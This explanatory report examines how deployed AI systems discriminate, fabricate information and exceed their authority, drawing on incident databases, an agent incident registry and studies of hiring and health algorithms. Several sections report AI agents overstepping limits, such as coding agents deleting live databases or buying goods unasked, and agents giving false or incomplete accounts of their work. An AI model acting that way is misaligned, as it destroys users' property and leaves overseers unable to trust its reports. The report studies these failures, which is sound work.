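# How deployed AI systems discriminate, invent information and exceed their authority

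## What a failure of a deployed AI system is

A deployed AI system is one that an organisation has put to real use, rather than one its makers are still testing. Companies and public bodies use such systems to rank job applicants, answer customers, pick out benefit claims for investigation and write software. Three of their many failure modes, or recurring ways of going wrong, affect people outside the laboratory most directly: a system screens people in a way that disadvantages a group, presents invented information as fact, or takes an action that nobody authorised.

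Three invented cases show how these differ.

A logistics company buys a résumé filter from a software vendor. The vendor trained the filter on records of people whom earlier customers had hired, most of whom were young, and it gives low scores to applicants who left university long ago. Few applicants over 40 reach a recruiter, even though nobody set an age limit.

An online shop runs a chatbot on its help page. A customer asks whether she can return headphones she has opened, and the chatbot answers that the shop refunds opened electronics within 60 days. The shop has never had such a policy.

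A developer asks a coding agent to repair a broken test setup, the copy of the firm's software where staff try out changes. The agent gets an access error, finds a password in a configuration file and uses it to delete and rebuild the database. The password is for the live database, so the firm loses its customers' orders.

The chatbot and the coding agent closely resemble real cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI support agent at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, that explained a login bug by citing a single-device policy that did not exist. It also describes a Cursor coding agent that, during a routine task on a staging system, deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds.

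### Models, systems and the people around them

In each case, "the AI" could mean the model or the whole AI system. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is a model together with the data, tools, permissions, interface and people around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews definitions from research, law and technical standards and draws a similar distinction, but does not count people as part of the system. It defines a model as an architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface. It attributes the capacity to act to the system. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. The coding agent's model produced the text of a delete command,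 and other software ran that command with a password that someone at the firm had left in a file.

The distinction matters because a system can be repaired while its model stays the same. If the configuration file had held only a password for the test database, the same command would have done no damage. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which the court had to make the same distinction. It convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material, and it held them at fault rather than the underlying model because components they had added had elicited the output.

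Responsibility also divides between organisations. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses a system, other than for personal and non-professional purposes. The vendor of the résumé filter, which chose the training records, is a provider. The logistics company is a deployer, and it chose to let the filter reject applicants before any recruiter looked at their résumés. One organisation can be both, as the shop is if it built its chatbot around a model rented from an AI company and runs it under the shop's name.

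An agent's authority is what the responsible person meant to allow it to do, while its permission is what its credentials and tools technically let it do. In the coding case, the developer meant the agent to touch the test setup, but the password let it do far more. At PocketOS, according to Wang and colleagues, the agent used an access token that someone had issued for managing internet domains but that could also be used to destroy live data. Usage of these terms varies. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that the ability to delete files does not give an agent permission to delete them, they use "permission" to mean what this report calls authority.

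### Unjustified group differences

The résumé filter is a screening system, software that scores, ranks or filters people for a job, a home, a loan, a benefit or an investigation. Such a system discriminates when its results differ between groups and its purpose does not justify the difference. Under European Union equality law, a rule that appears neutral is indirect discrimination if it puts people of a particular age at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. American lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule or tool that appears neutral disadvantages a protected group.

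Suppose the company is hiring forklift drivers and the filter rejects everyone without a forklift licence. Even if it rejects more older applicants than younger ones, the company can justify it because the job requires a licence. Filtering by years since graduation is harder to defend. That number is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of another. The company might hope it indicates up-to-date knowledge, but it tracks age much more closely.

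A single rejection reveals almost nothing about whether a filter discriminates by age. Suppose 600 people under 40 and 400 people aged 40 or over apply. The filter passes 180 of the younger applicants (30 percent) and 60 of the older ones (15 percent). The impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.5. A rejected 52-year-old knows none of these figures, and the filter also rejected 420 younger applicants. Even ten older applicants comparing results could learn little. If each had the same 30 percent chance as the younger applicants, a group of ten would still see one pass or none about 15 percent of the time. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the results of all 400 older applicants, because equal chances would yield about 120 passes, with a standard deviation of about nine, and the filter yielded 60.

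European judges faced the same difficulty long before AI. Wengdahl concluded in *Indirect Discrimination and the European Court of Justice* that statistical evidence remains indispensable in cases of indirect sex discrimination, because in practice the claimant has to prove a collective disadvantage. Statistics are not always necessary for indirect discrimination on grounds of nationality, which claimants can show at the individual level. A document can sometimes replace statistics as evidence. A line of code that rejected everyone born before 1980 would be strong evidence of discrimination by itself, but a model trained on past hires may not contain any such line. Selection rates also cannot establish whether the purpose justifies the gap, so the company needs evidence about the job, such as whether recent graduates do it better.

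### Content with no basis

Fabrication is invented content that a system presents as fact. Most researchers call it hallucination, a word with several meanings. Content is fabricated if it has no basis in any source, which is not quite the same as being false. If the chatbot had repeated last year's refund policy from an old web page, its answer would have been wrong but not invented. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, likewise separates hallucination, meaning an unsupported real-world fact, from error, meaning any other incorrect output. Its annotators also marked cautious answers as free of hallucination. The most cautious response is abstention, when a model declines to answer because it is unsure. If the chatbot had referred the customer to an employee, it would not have fabricated anything.

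Inventing things in fiction isn't a failure either. *HAD* (2025), which sets out a taxonomy for training hallucination detectors, exempts creative writing and distinguishes invented entities from invented statements about real ones. A court case that never took place is an invented entity, while the 60-day refund is an invented statement about a real shop.

Whether an output counts as a hallucination can depend on the source used to check it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. This answer is correct about the real world but is a hallucination when judged against the passage. The paper therefore proposes that evaluators specify a reference,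 such as a document or a database, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. They then split the output into claims and label each one true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

That definition is too narrow for the chatbot because it excludes unknown claims. If the shop had never written anything about opened headphones, the 60-day promise would contradict nothing, but the chatbot would still have made it up. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) defines factual fabrication to include claims that no available source can verify. That fits the customer's position better, since she relied on a promise that nobody at the shop had made.

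Whichever definition applies, a checker can identify an invention from a single output. The checker needs the transcript of that conversation and the shop's terms, but not a record of what the chatbot told anyone else. Most of the work is proving that no source exists, which is quick when the shop has every policy it ever issued and slower when the invented item is a scientific article or a foreign court judgment.

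### Actions beyond what someone delegated

Overreach is any action an agent takes outside its authority, even one that its permissions allow and that does no harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails. Emily finds that it removed only promotions and low-priority messages. She has lost nothing of value, but the agent has made a decision that she had kept for herself.

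An AI agent can overreach by reading information as well as by taking actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) included both kinds of overreach in a study where people supervised an agent through a scripted day of errands. The agent telephoned an airport when the task did not call for it, and it read the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget.

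An action alone doesn't show whether an agent exceeded its authority. An agent that wipes a live database is doing its job if the developer asked it to, and the log of its actions could be identical if the developer hadn't. The evidence therefore has to include the instruction and anything else that set the limits of the task. Sometimes the limit is explicit. Wang and colleagues describe how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during a declared freeze on all changes. More often the instruction doesn't state the limit. In another incident they describe, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. He had not forbidden a purchase, but most people would read his request as asking only for information.

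Zhang and colleagues address this gap by writing down the limits before a test begins. Each task has three parts: the instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that fall outside it. In one task, an agent is allowed to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not to post there from the user's account. The agent posts sensitive code in a forum reply and then delivers the correct fix, so it completes the task and exceeds its authority in the same run. Written limits make overreach fairly reliable to judge. A human annotator and an AI judge agreed about it in 97 of 100 sampled runs. But real users seldom draw up such a list, and the method misses any overreach that nobody foresaw when writing it.

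A failure doesn't have to involve harm, so not every failure is an incident, meaning a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Emily's inbox would hardly qualify. Collections of incidents use different criteria, and the public AI Incident Database invites people to submit an event even when they doubt that it counts. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" only for graver results, such as death, serious damage to property, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

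### Failures in combination

After the deletion, the coding agent might send the developer a message saying that it reset the test database and left live data untouched. The deletion was overreach, and the message would be a fabrication that anyone could expose by comparing it with the log of commands. But the developer may well read only the message. People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is called automation bias. Here it would leave the firm unaware of the loss until customers began to ask about their orders.

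OpenAI found both of these faults in a model before release. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. According to the press reports gathered in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model sometimes went further in tests than users had told it to and did not always describe its own work accurately.

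False reports of work are common even when no one alleges that the agent exceeded its authority. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents with the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files and logged which files they opened. The agents skipped at least one file in 68 percent of runs, and in 80 percent of those incomplete runs the final answer either claimed a full review or did not mention the skipped files. Smyth and colleagues distinguish this from hallucination because the agent already has records that contradict its claim. It is still fabrication,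 because the claim contradicts its source, the log. Neither study measured how often a false report follows an unauthorised action, and the two do not always occur together. The Replit agent, for example, said that it had deleted the database without permission.

Overreach can also involve discrimination. A student of Asian descent asked an image tool, Playground AI, to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Wang and colleagues class this as a system doing more than the user asked, and the one picture is enough to show that. To establish discrimination, someone would have to submit portraits of many people with the same request and compare the results.

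Cases like these can be explained by the model's limits or by the decisions of the firm that deployed it. A more capable model might have recognized that the password was for live data, and the firm could have kept that password out of the agent's reach. The claim at issue is that governance explains these failures better than model capability does. Governance here means the decisions about where a system is used, what it may do, who checks it and who answers for it. If the claim is right, the same model should fail often under one set of decisions and rarely under another, and a more capable model should keep failing in much the same way if those decisions don't change.

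## What incident records can and cannot show

Testing that prediction requires a list of failures, which several public databases provide. Their editors work mostly from news stories, security advisories and other published accounts. An event therefore enters the record only if somebody noticed it, somebody published an account of it, and it matches what the editors count as an incident.

### How a report becomes a record

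The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors group the reports about one event under a single incident number. In August 2026, for example, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI scribe, which a doctor used to write up an appointment with a patient named Rebecca Green, falsely stated that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The story became Incident 1695 in September. Its title includes the word "reportedly", as many of the database's titles do, because the editors rely on what others have published.

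An incident can be recorded even if the AI did not malfunction. In Incident 1690, a police lieutenant in Kansas used a licence-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife. A local television station covered his arrest in October 2022, almost four years before the story was added to the database.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy) repository relies on human editors. It covers any kind of automation and includes controversies as well as incidents. One entry is about a Figma design tool that kept reproducing Apple's weather app when users gave it generic requests.

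The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, automates much more of the work. Its monitor uses software to group news articles that cover the same event. The monitor distinguishes incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, and from "complementary information". It also publishes an AI-generated reason for each label. It labelled an article about the privacy risks of AI notetakers a hazard; the article reported no harm to anyone. It labelled a self-driving car's near collision with a schoolgirl an incident. The generated reason cited a definition that covers injury or harm, although the car had injured nobody.

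These choices affect the totals. In September 2026 the OECD monitor held about 17,600 incidents and hazards. In June 2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,505 records and AIAAIC had 2,249. Even these last two, both edited by hand, differ a good deal in content. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 AI Incident Database entries with "agent" in their titles and found only six events in both. The tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports under five classification schemes, so it also lacks any incidents that database missed.

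### The Agent Incident Registry

General incident databases seldom systematically record how an agent went wrong, including what tools it had and what triggered the failure. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap with *The Agent Incident Registry*, which contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 by merging 115 duplicates.

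Each record needs a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that the source made the claim. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person reviewed all of them. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so the review did not measure how often two people working independently would agree. The team discloses a conflict of interest because its employer sells security products for agents.

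The registry separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible. Replit's deletion of a live database counts as realised harm. A crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data counts as a demonstration, because researchers showed that the attack worked but nobody documented harm to a customer.

By this test, 184 of the 487 records (38 percent) involve realised harm. The share varies enormously with how each event came to light:

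| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

This is roughly what one would expect, because people usually learn of a safety failure from the damage it did, whereas researchers disclose a weakness hoping the vendor will fix it before it does any. If the curators had found another 200 harmless disclosures, the overall share of records involving harm would have fallen from 38 to 27 percent, even though no agent had become safer.

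One prolific publisher can also change the figures. Kumar and colleagues ran most of their analysis on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24 percent) involve realised harm. One security research site was the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involve realised harm. Excluding that site's records raises the share to 31 percent, and excluding those from the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

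The 92 safety failures include most of the registry's evidence on overreach, such as cases of agents running destructive commands or publishing things without being asked. Realised harm occurred in 87 of them. This 95 percent share does not measure how often safety failures cause harm in general, because hardly anyone would write about a harmless one, such as an agent deleting a temporary file without permission.

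### Autonomy and realised harm

Among the registry's 336 records, the share with realised harm is larger for the more autonomous systems. It is 8 percent both for assistants, which act within an exchange that the user started, and for copilots, which need approval for a consequential step. It is 24 percent for semi-autonomous agents such as Replit's, which can take several consequential steps within a delegated task without asking about each one, and 54 percent for fully autonomous agents, which keep acting with no human check.

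A reader might conclude that giving an agent more freedom makes harm several times more likely. Splitting the records by how they came to light suggests another explanation:

| Autonomy shown in the event | Harm in attacks in the wild and safety failures | Harm in disclosures and demonstrations | Harm in all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Approval-gated copilot | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
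| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 169 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 32 of 59 (54%) |

At every level of autonomy, at least three-quarters of the attacks and safety failures involve harm, while disclosures and demonstrations rarely do. The levels differ mainly in their mix of these record types. Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records but only 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. Most of the apparent effect of autonomy disappeared when Kumar and colleagues recalculated the share of records involving harm, across the whole registry, as though every level had the same mix. The recalculated shares were 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, in order of rising autonomy.

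But the adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is harmless. Some rest on very few cases, and only three approval-gated events fall outside research and disclosure. If autonomy does cause accidents, those accidents would enter the registry as safety failures, and the adjustment would remove part of the effect it was supposed to reveal. The registry also has no figures on how many assistants and autonomous agents were in use. Its records are compatible with autonomy being very dangerous or making little difference.

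### The Carnegie Mellon study

The largest study of how agents fail the people around them, from Carnegie Mellon University, supplied several of the cases in the previous section. Wang and colleagues started with all 3,754 records that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC held on 17 June 2026. They searched for 98 named agent products, the tag "agentic" and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They found 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates.

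They then read the sources for each candidate and excluded 255. In 135 the subject was not a deployed agent, in 52 the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents. To see what the search had missed, they screened a random 280 of the 2,775 records it had not picked up and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate the search missed around 230 incidents, so the 695 are probably about three-quarters of the relevant cases in the two databases.

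Two researchers derived the failure modes by describing what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouping the descriptions and revising the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They then separately coded 139 incidents to test whether they agreed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy. Those are good scores, but only one person coded each of the remaining 556 incidents.

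They used only two levels of autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes. At high autonomy, the agent leads and the user delegates, approves or observes. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. An incident can involve several failure modes, so the counts below add up to more than 695.

| Failure mode | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
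| Unclear role: people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility: users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control: users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
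| Boundary violation: the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention: an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair: those affected can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
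| Behavioural drift: behaviour moves away from the agent's role or the user's wishes over time | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority: access granted for one purpose carries over to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency: users come to rely on the agent for support or judgment | 54 | 49 | 5 |

Boundary violation, the most common mode, is similar to what this report calls overreach but broader. It includes a case where Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Boundary violations appear in about 38 percent of the incidents at each level of autonomy, including the highest.

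All twelve modes occur at both levels, but they take different forms. When Microsoft Copilot gave false information about a German journalist, the output could in principle be corrected, although the correction lasted only three days. Google's Antigravity agent wiped an entire drive while trying to clear one project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

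The finding is weaker than it sounds. Wang and colleagues derived the modes from a collection in which almost two-thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy, and they acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories. Broad categories are also likely to include incidents at both levels of autonomy. "No timely intervention" has only six incidents at low autonomy, and "unhealthy dependency" has only five at high autonomy. The two levels are also hard to compare because the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and the highly autonomous ones fall mostly in the later years, when the models were better.

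Wang and colleagues argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on how an organisation configures an agent, and not only on the underlying model. If OpenAI's Operator had only been able to report what it found, the journalist who asked about cheap eggs would have received a list rather than a delivery. That is surely right, but it is inferred from how the product works. The collection contains no controlled comparison in which the same model did the same task under two configurations.

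The records also lack the details needed for such a comparison. Neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC has a field for the agent's autonomy, the number of actions since a person last intervened, or whether the agent had to stop for approval. The Agent Incident Registry has fields for some of this, but its sources rarely contain the information needed to fill them. Of its 487 records, 390 don't show whether a safeguard worked, and none show the level of tool access. Successful safeguards are even harder to find, because people usually don't publish a story when an approval prompt stops an agent from deleting a database.

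### How an editor creates a cluster

The AI Incident Database gained 148 entries from May to July 2026. Fifteen of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. They include 14 of the 25 entries under political influence operations, mostly AI-generated videos of politicians and voters.

Kosovo's June election only partly explains the cluster of incidents recorded there. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) says that reports of manipulated media around the election prompted a search of the local press, which also turned up earlier incidents, some from 2025, that foreign media had ignored. Atherton, the lead editor, warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country or involves a particular company. A similar search of Moldova's local press might have produced a cluster there too.

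An entry's date is also easy to misread, because the database may add an incident years after it happened. The batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, which police allegedly based on a facial recognition lead. It leaves out several notable events from late July 2026 that involved agents, because the editors processed them after the cutoff. According to Atherton's winter roundup, the database added 108 entries in the three months to January. It added 109 in the next three. The rise to 148 might reflect more incidents, more reporting or more work by the editors, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

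The Kosovo search did improve the record. Most collections draw more heavily on English-language sources, and Kumar and colleagues also relied on English-language searches. Searching one neglected place can show that incidents happened there, but not that they were more common there than elsewhere.

### Failures that seldom become incidents

Companies don't make all their failures public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI classed two newly disclosed incidents as "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Some of those episodes may not involve harm or systems in public use, so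 they aren't directly comparable with the registry's 487 records. Still, the public record clearly contains a small part of what the companies know.

Discrimination often goes unrecorded because nobody knows it has happened. The older applicants whom the logistics company's filter turned away each received an ordinary rejection, so they had nothing for a journalist to report, unlike the customer whom the shop's chatbot promised a refund.

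The May to July batch fits this pattern. The editors placed 19 of the 148 entries in a group that includes invented citations and other errors in formal records, 11 in a group on agents and cybersecurity, and 5 in a group on economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. Only one title explicitly alleges that a system disadvantaged a protected group. That entry is about Meta, whose AI-assisted layoffs allegedly fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave. Another entry alleges that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored applicants, but its title doesn't mention differences between groups.

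The public also learned about Amazon's hiring tool, an older and better-known case, through the press. According to the AI Incident Database, Amazon developed the tool between 2014 and 2017 and trained it on a decade of résumés that came mostly from men.

The Agent Incident Registry can't correct the imbalance because it excludes most screening systems. Its scope rules leave out non-generative classifiers that decide eligibility or rank people, as well as audits of bias in a model's output. Kumar and colleagues state that the registry cannot support claims about automated discrimination in general. These limits are reasonable for a study of agents, but they make the registry's record counts meaningless for comparing overreach with discrimination.

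Even when a database includes a discriminatory system, the incident count can understate the system's reach. The registry gives a whole campaign or event one record, regardless of how many people it affected. The AI Incident Database would also usually count a hiring filter that wronged thousands of applicants as one incident, the same as a single deleted inbox.

### What a failure rate requires

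Calculating a failure rate requires a count of uses as well as a count of failures. Suppose one agent appears in 30 incident records after three million tasks, and another appears in six after 100,000 tasks. The first agent has five times as many records, but its recorded rate is one incident per 100,000 tasks, compared with six for the second. Even this comparison assumes that the same proportion of each agent's failures was recorded.

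The databases have no such count. The OECD monitor does publish incidents as a share of all AI news, and notes that the share has fallen even as incidents seem to attract more attention. The share could have fallen simply because journalists are writing more about other AI topics, such as companies' share prices. Voluntary reports in aviation have a similar limitation. NASA, which has long collected them, states that they can't be used to estimate how often a problem occurs or whether it is becoming more common.

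Providers and deployers usually hold the numbers missing from incident records. A firm can use its logs to count an agent's tasks, then check a random sample for unauthorised actions, including those nobody complained about. A shop can do the same with its chatbot's answers. An employer using a screening system needs to know how many people in each group applied and how many of them the system passed.

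## How a screening system comes to disadvantage a group

An employer that counts the applicants and passes in each group may find that its system passes a much smaller share of one group than of the others. The cause can lie at any step in building or using the system: choosing what it should predict, collecting past cases, selecting the inputs, training a model, setting a cut-off, or deciding what happens to people below it. Some systems skip most of these steps because they use a rule that somebody wrote instead of a trained model.

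### An explicit rule

In 2022, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, an e-learning company that recruited tutors through an online platform. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the agency alleged that the company had programmed the platform to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that the platform had rejected over 200 people this way. One applicant gave her real birth date and was immediately rejected. About a day later she applied again, changing only her birth date to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

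The two applications are unusually direct evidence because they differed only in birth date. No court ruled on the allegations, which iTutorGroup denied, and the company paid $365,000 to settle. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the September 2023 settlement barred the company from asking for a birth date before making a job offer if it resumed hiring tutors in the United States. If the EEOC was right, the platform worked as programmed, so better software would not have prevented the discrimination.

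### A bad proxy for the target

A model is trained to predict a target, often called the label, from past records. An organisation usually cares about something its records don't contain, such as how ill a patient is or how good an employee would be, so developers pick a proxy from the records.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a case of this in American health care. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict how much their care would cost the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

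The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted cost as its makers intended, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own biases. Because of this difference in cost, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score, and even a model that predicted cost perfectly would have reproduced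 the gap.

To estimate the effect on admissions to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

### Preferences learned from past decisions

Hiring tools can have the same problem because they often learn from recruiters' past choices or supervisors' ratings. If those people favoured one group, a model that predicts their judgments well will favour it too.

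Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known example. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relied on five people familiar with the project, who described programs that gave applicants between one and five stars. The training résumés came mostly from men. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writes that the tool marked down graduates of certain women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's". Nobody needed to write a rule against women for this to happen because, as Goodman explains, a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data will almost inevitably reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

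Amazon noticed the problem in 2015 and edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, it abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not be sure that the tool wouldn't learn other ways to discriminate. Bias may not have been the only reason, since the version of Dastin's story in Arab News (2018) links the closure to almost random results. The case is good evidence of how a model picks up a preference, but Dastin calls the tool experimental, so we can't infer much about how many women lost a job because of it.

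### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Amazon had reason to worry about other ways a system could disadvantage women. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally good qualifications applied to a firm, and its recruiters hired 300 of the men and 150 of the women. Suppose also that 400 of the women and 50 of the men listed netball as a hobby, and that the recruiters ignored it. On average, they would have hired 60 of the women who played and 15 of the men who played, which is 17 percent of the netball players, compared with 24 percent of everyone else.

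A model trained on these records without the applicants' sex will learn to score netball players lower. Netball has no bearing on the work and did not influence the recruiters, but in these data it correlates with sex. If the firm deleted the hobby as well, the model might rely on a college, a career break or a part-time job instead. *Into the Abyss*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, gives postcodes and association memberships as further examples. Each clue may be weak on its own, but a model can combine dozens of them.

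In the hospital's case, deleting race from the inputs failed for a different reason. The algorithm already excluded race, and the gap arose because it was trained to predict spending. Even if none of its inputs had revealed anything about race, it would have ranked sick patients with low spending too low, and more of those patients were Black.

A large language model can rate groups differently even if it has never seen the employer's past decisions. From the vast amounts of text it is trained on, it learns to associate names, places, schools and phrases with kinds of people. Spelman College on a résumé suggests a Black woman, a first name can suggest an age or ethnicity, and an unusual idiom can suggest that the applicant grew up speaking another language. Removing the name leaves the other clues in place. A model that can infer someone's group won't necessarily rate that person differently,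 so researchers audit models using résumés that differ only in one such clue.

An employer that deletes applicants' sex or race from its records can make discrimination harder to find, because it can no longer calculate selection rates for each group. It can avoid this by storing the group data separately and using them only for checks, not in the scoring model.

### Training, cut-offs and what people do with a score

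Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error across all the records, so patterns in the largest group count most. In a firm's records, gaps in employment might predict poor performance among men but not among women, whose gaps mostly reflect parental leave. If nine in ten records belong to men, a simple model will penalise gaps for everyone. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns more generally that the data behind automated employment tools don't sufficiently reflect all workers.

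The cut-off can matter as much as the model. Suppose the scores of two groups form bell curves of the same width, with the second group's average half a standard deviation lower. The employer could set any of these cut-offs:

| Share of first group passing | Share of second group passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.37 |

Every row uses the same model and the same ranking of applicants. A vendor could test its product with a generous cut-off and find a modest difference between groups, and a customer with few vacancies could then use a stricter cut-off and produce a severe one.

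People can also correct a score's bias or pass it along. The hospital's doctors could decide whom to enrol, but their judgment removed only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

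### The impact ratio and the four-fifths guideline

Suppose a system advances 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 18 of 100 in another. The selection rates are 30 and 18 percent, so the impact ratio is 18/30, or 0.60. Under a guideline in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, also called disparate impact. The guideline dates from 1978 and covers race, sex and ethnic group, so applying it to age, as one might with the logistics company's filter, is only an analogy. The EEOC has called the guideline a "rule of thumb" that also applies to algorithmic tools, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

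A ratio of 0.60 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which step produced the gap, whether anyone intended it or whether the job justifies it.

A gap in pass rates might also be luck, especially when the groups are small. If 6 of 20 applicants advanced in one group and 2 of 10 in the other, the ratio of the pass rates would be 0.67, and one more pass in the smaller group would raise it to 1.00. Even with groups of 200 and 100, if every applicant had the same 30 percent chance of advancing, one group's pass rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's almost a quarter of the time.

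A significance test is more informative here. It estimates how often a gap at least this large would appear if both groups had equal chances. For 60 of 200 against 18 of 100, a standard test gives about 2.5 percent, so luck alone could produce the gap but is unlikely to.

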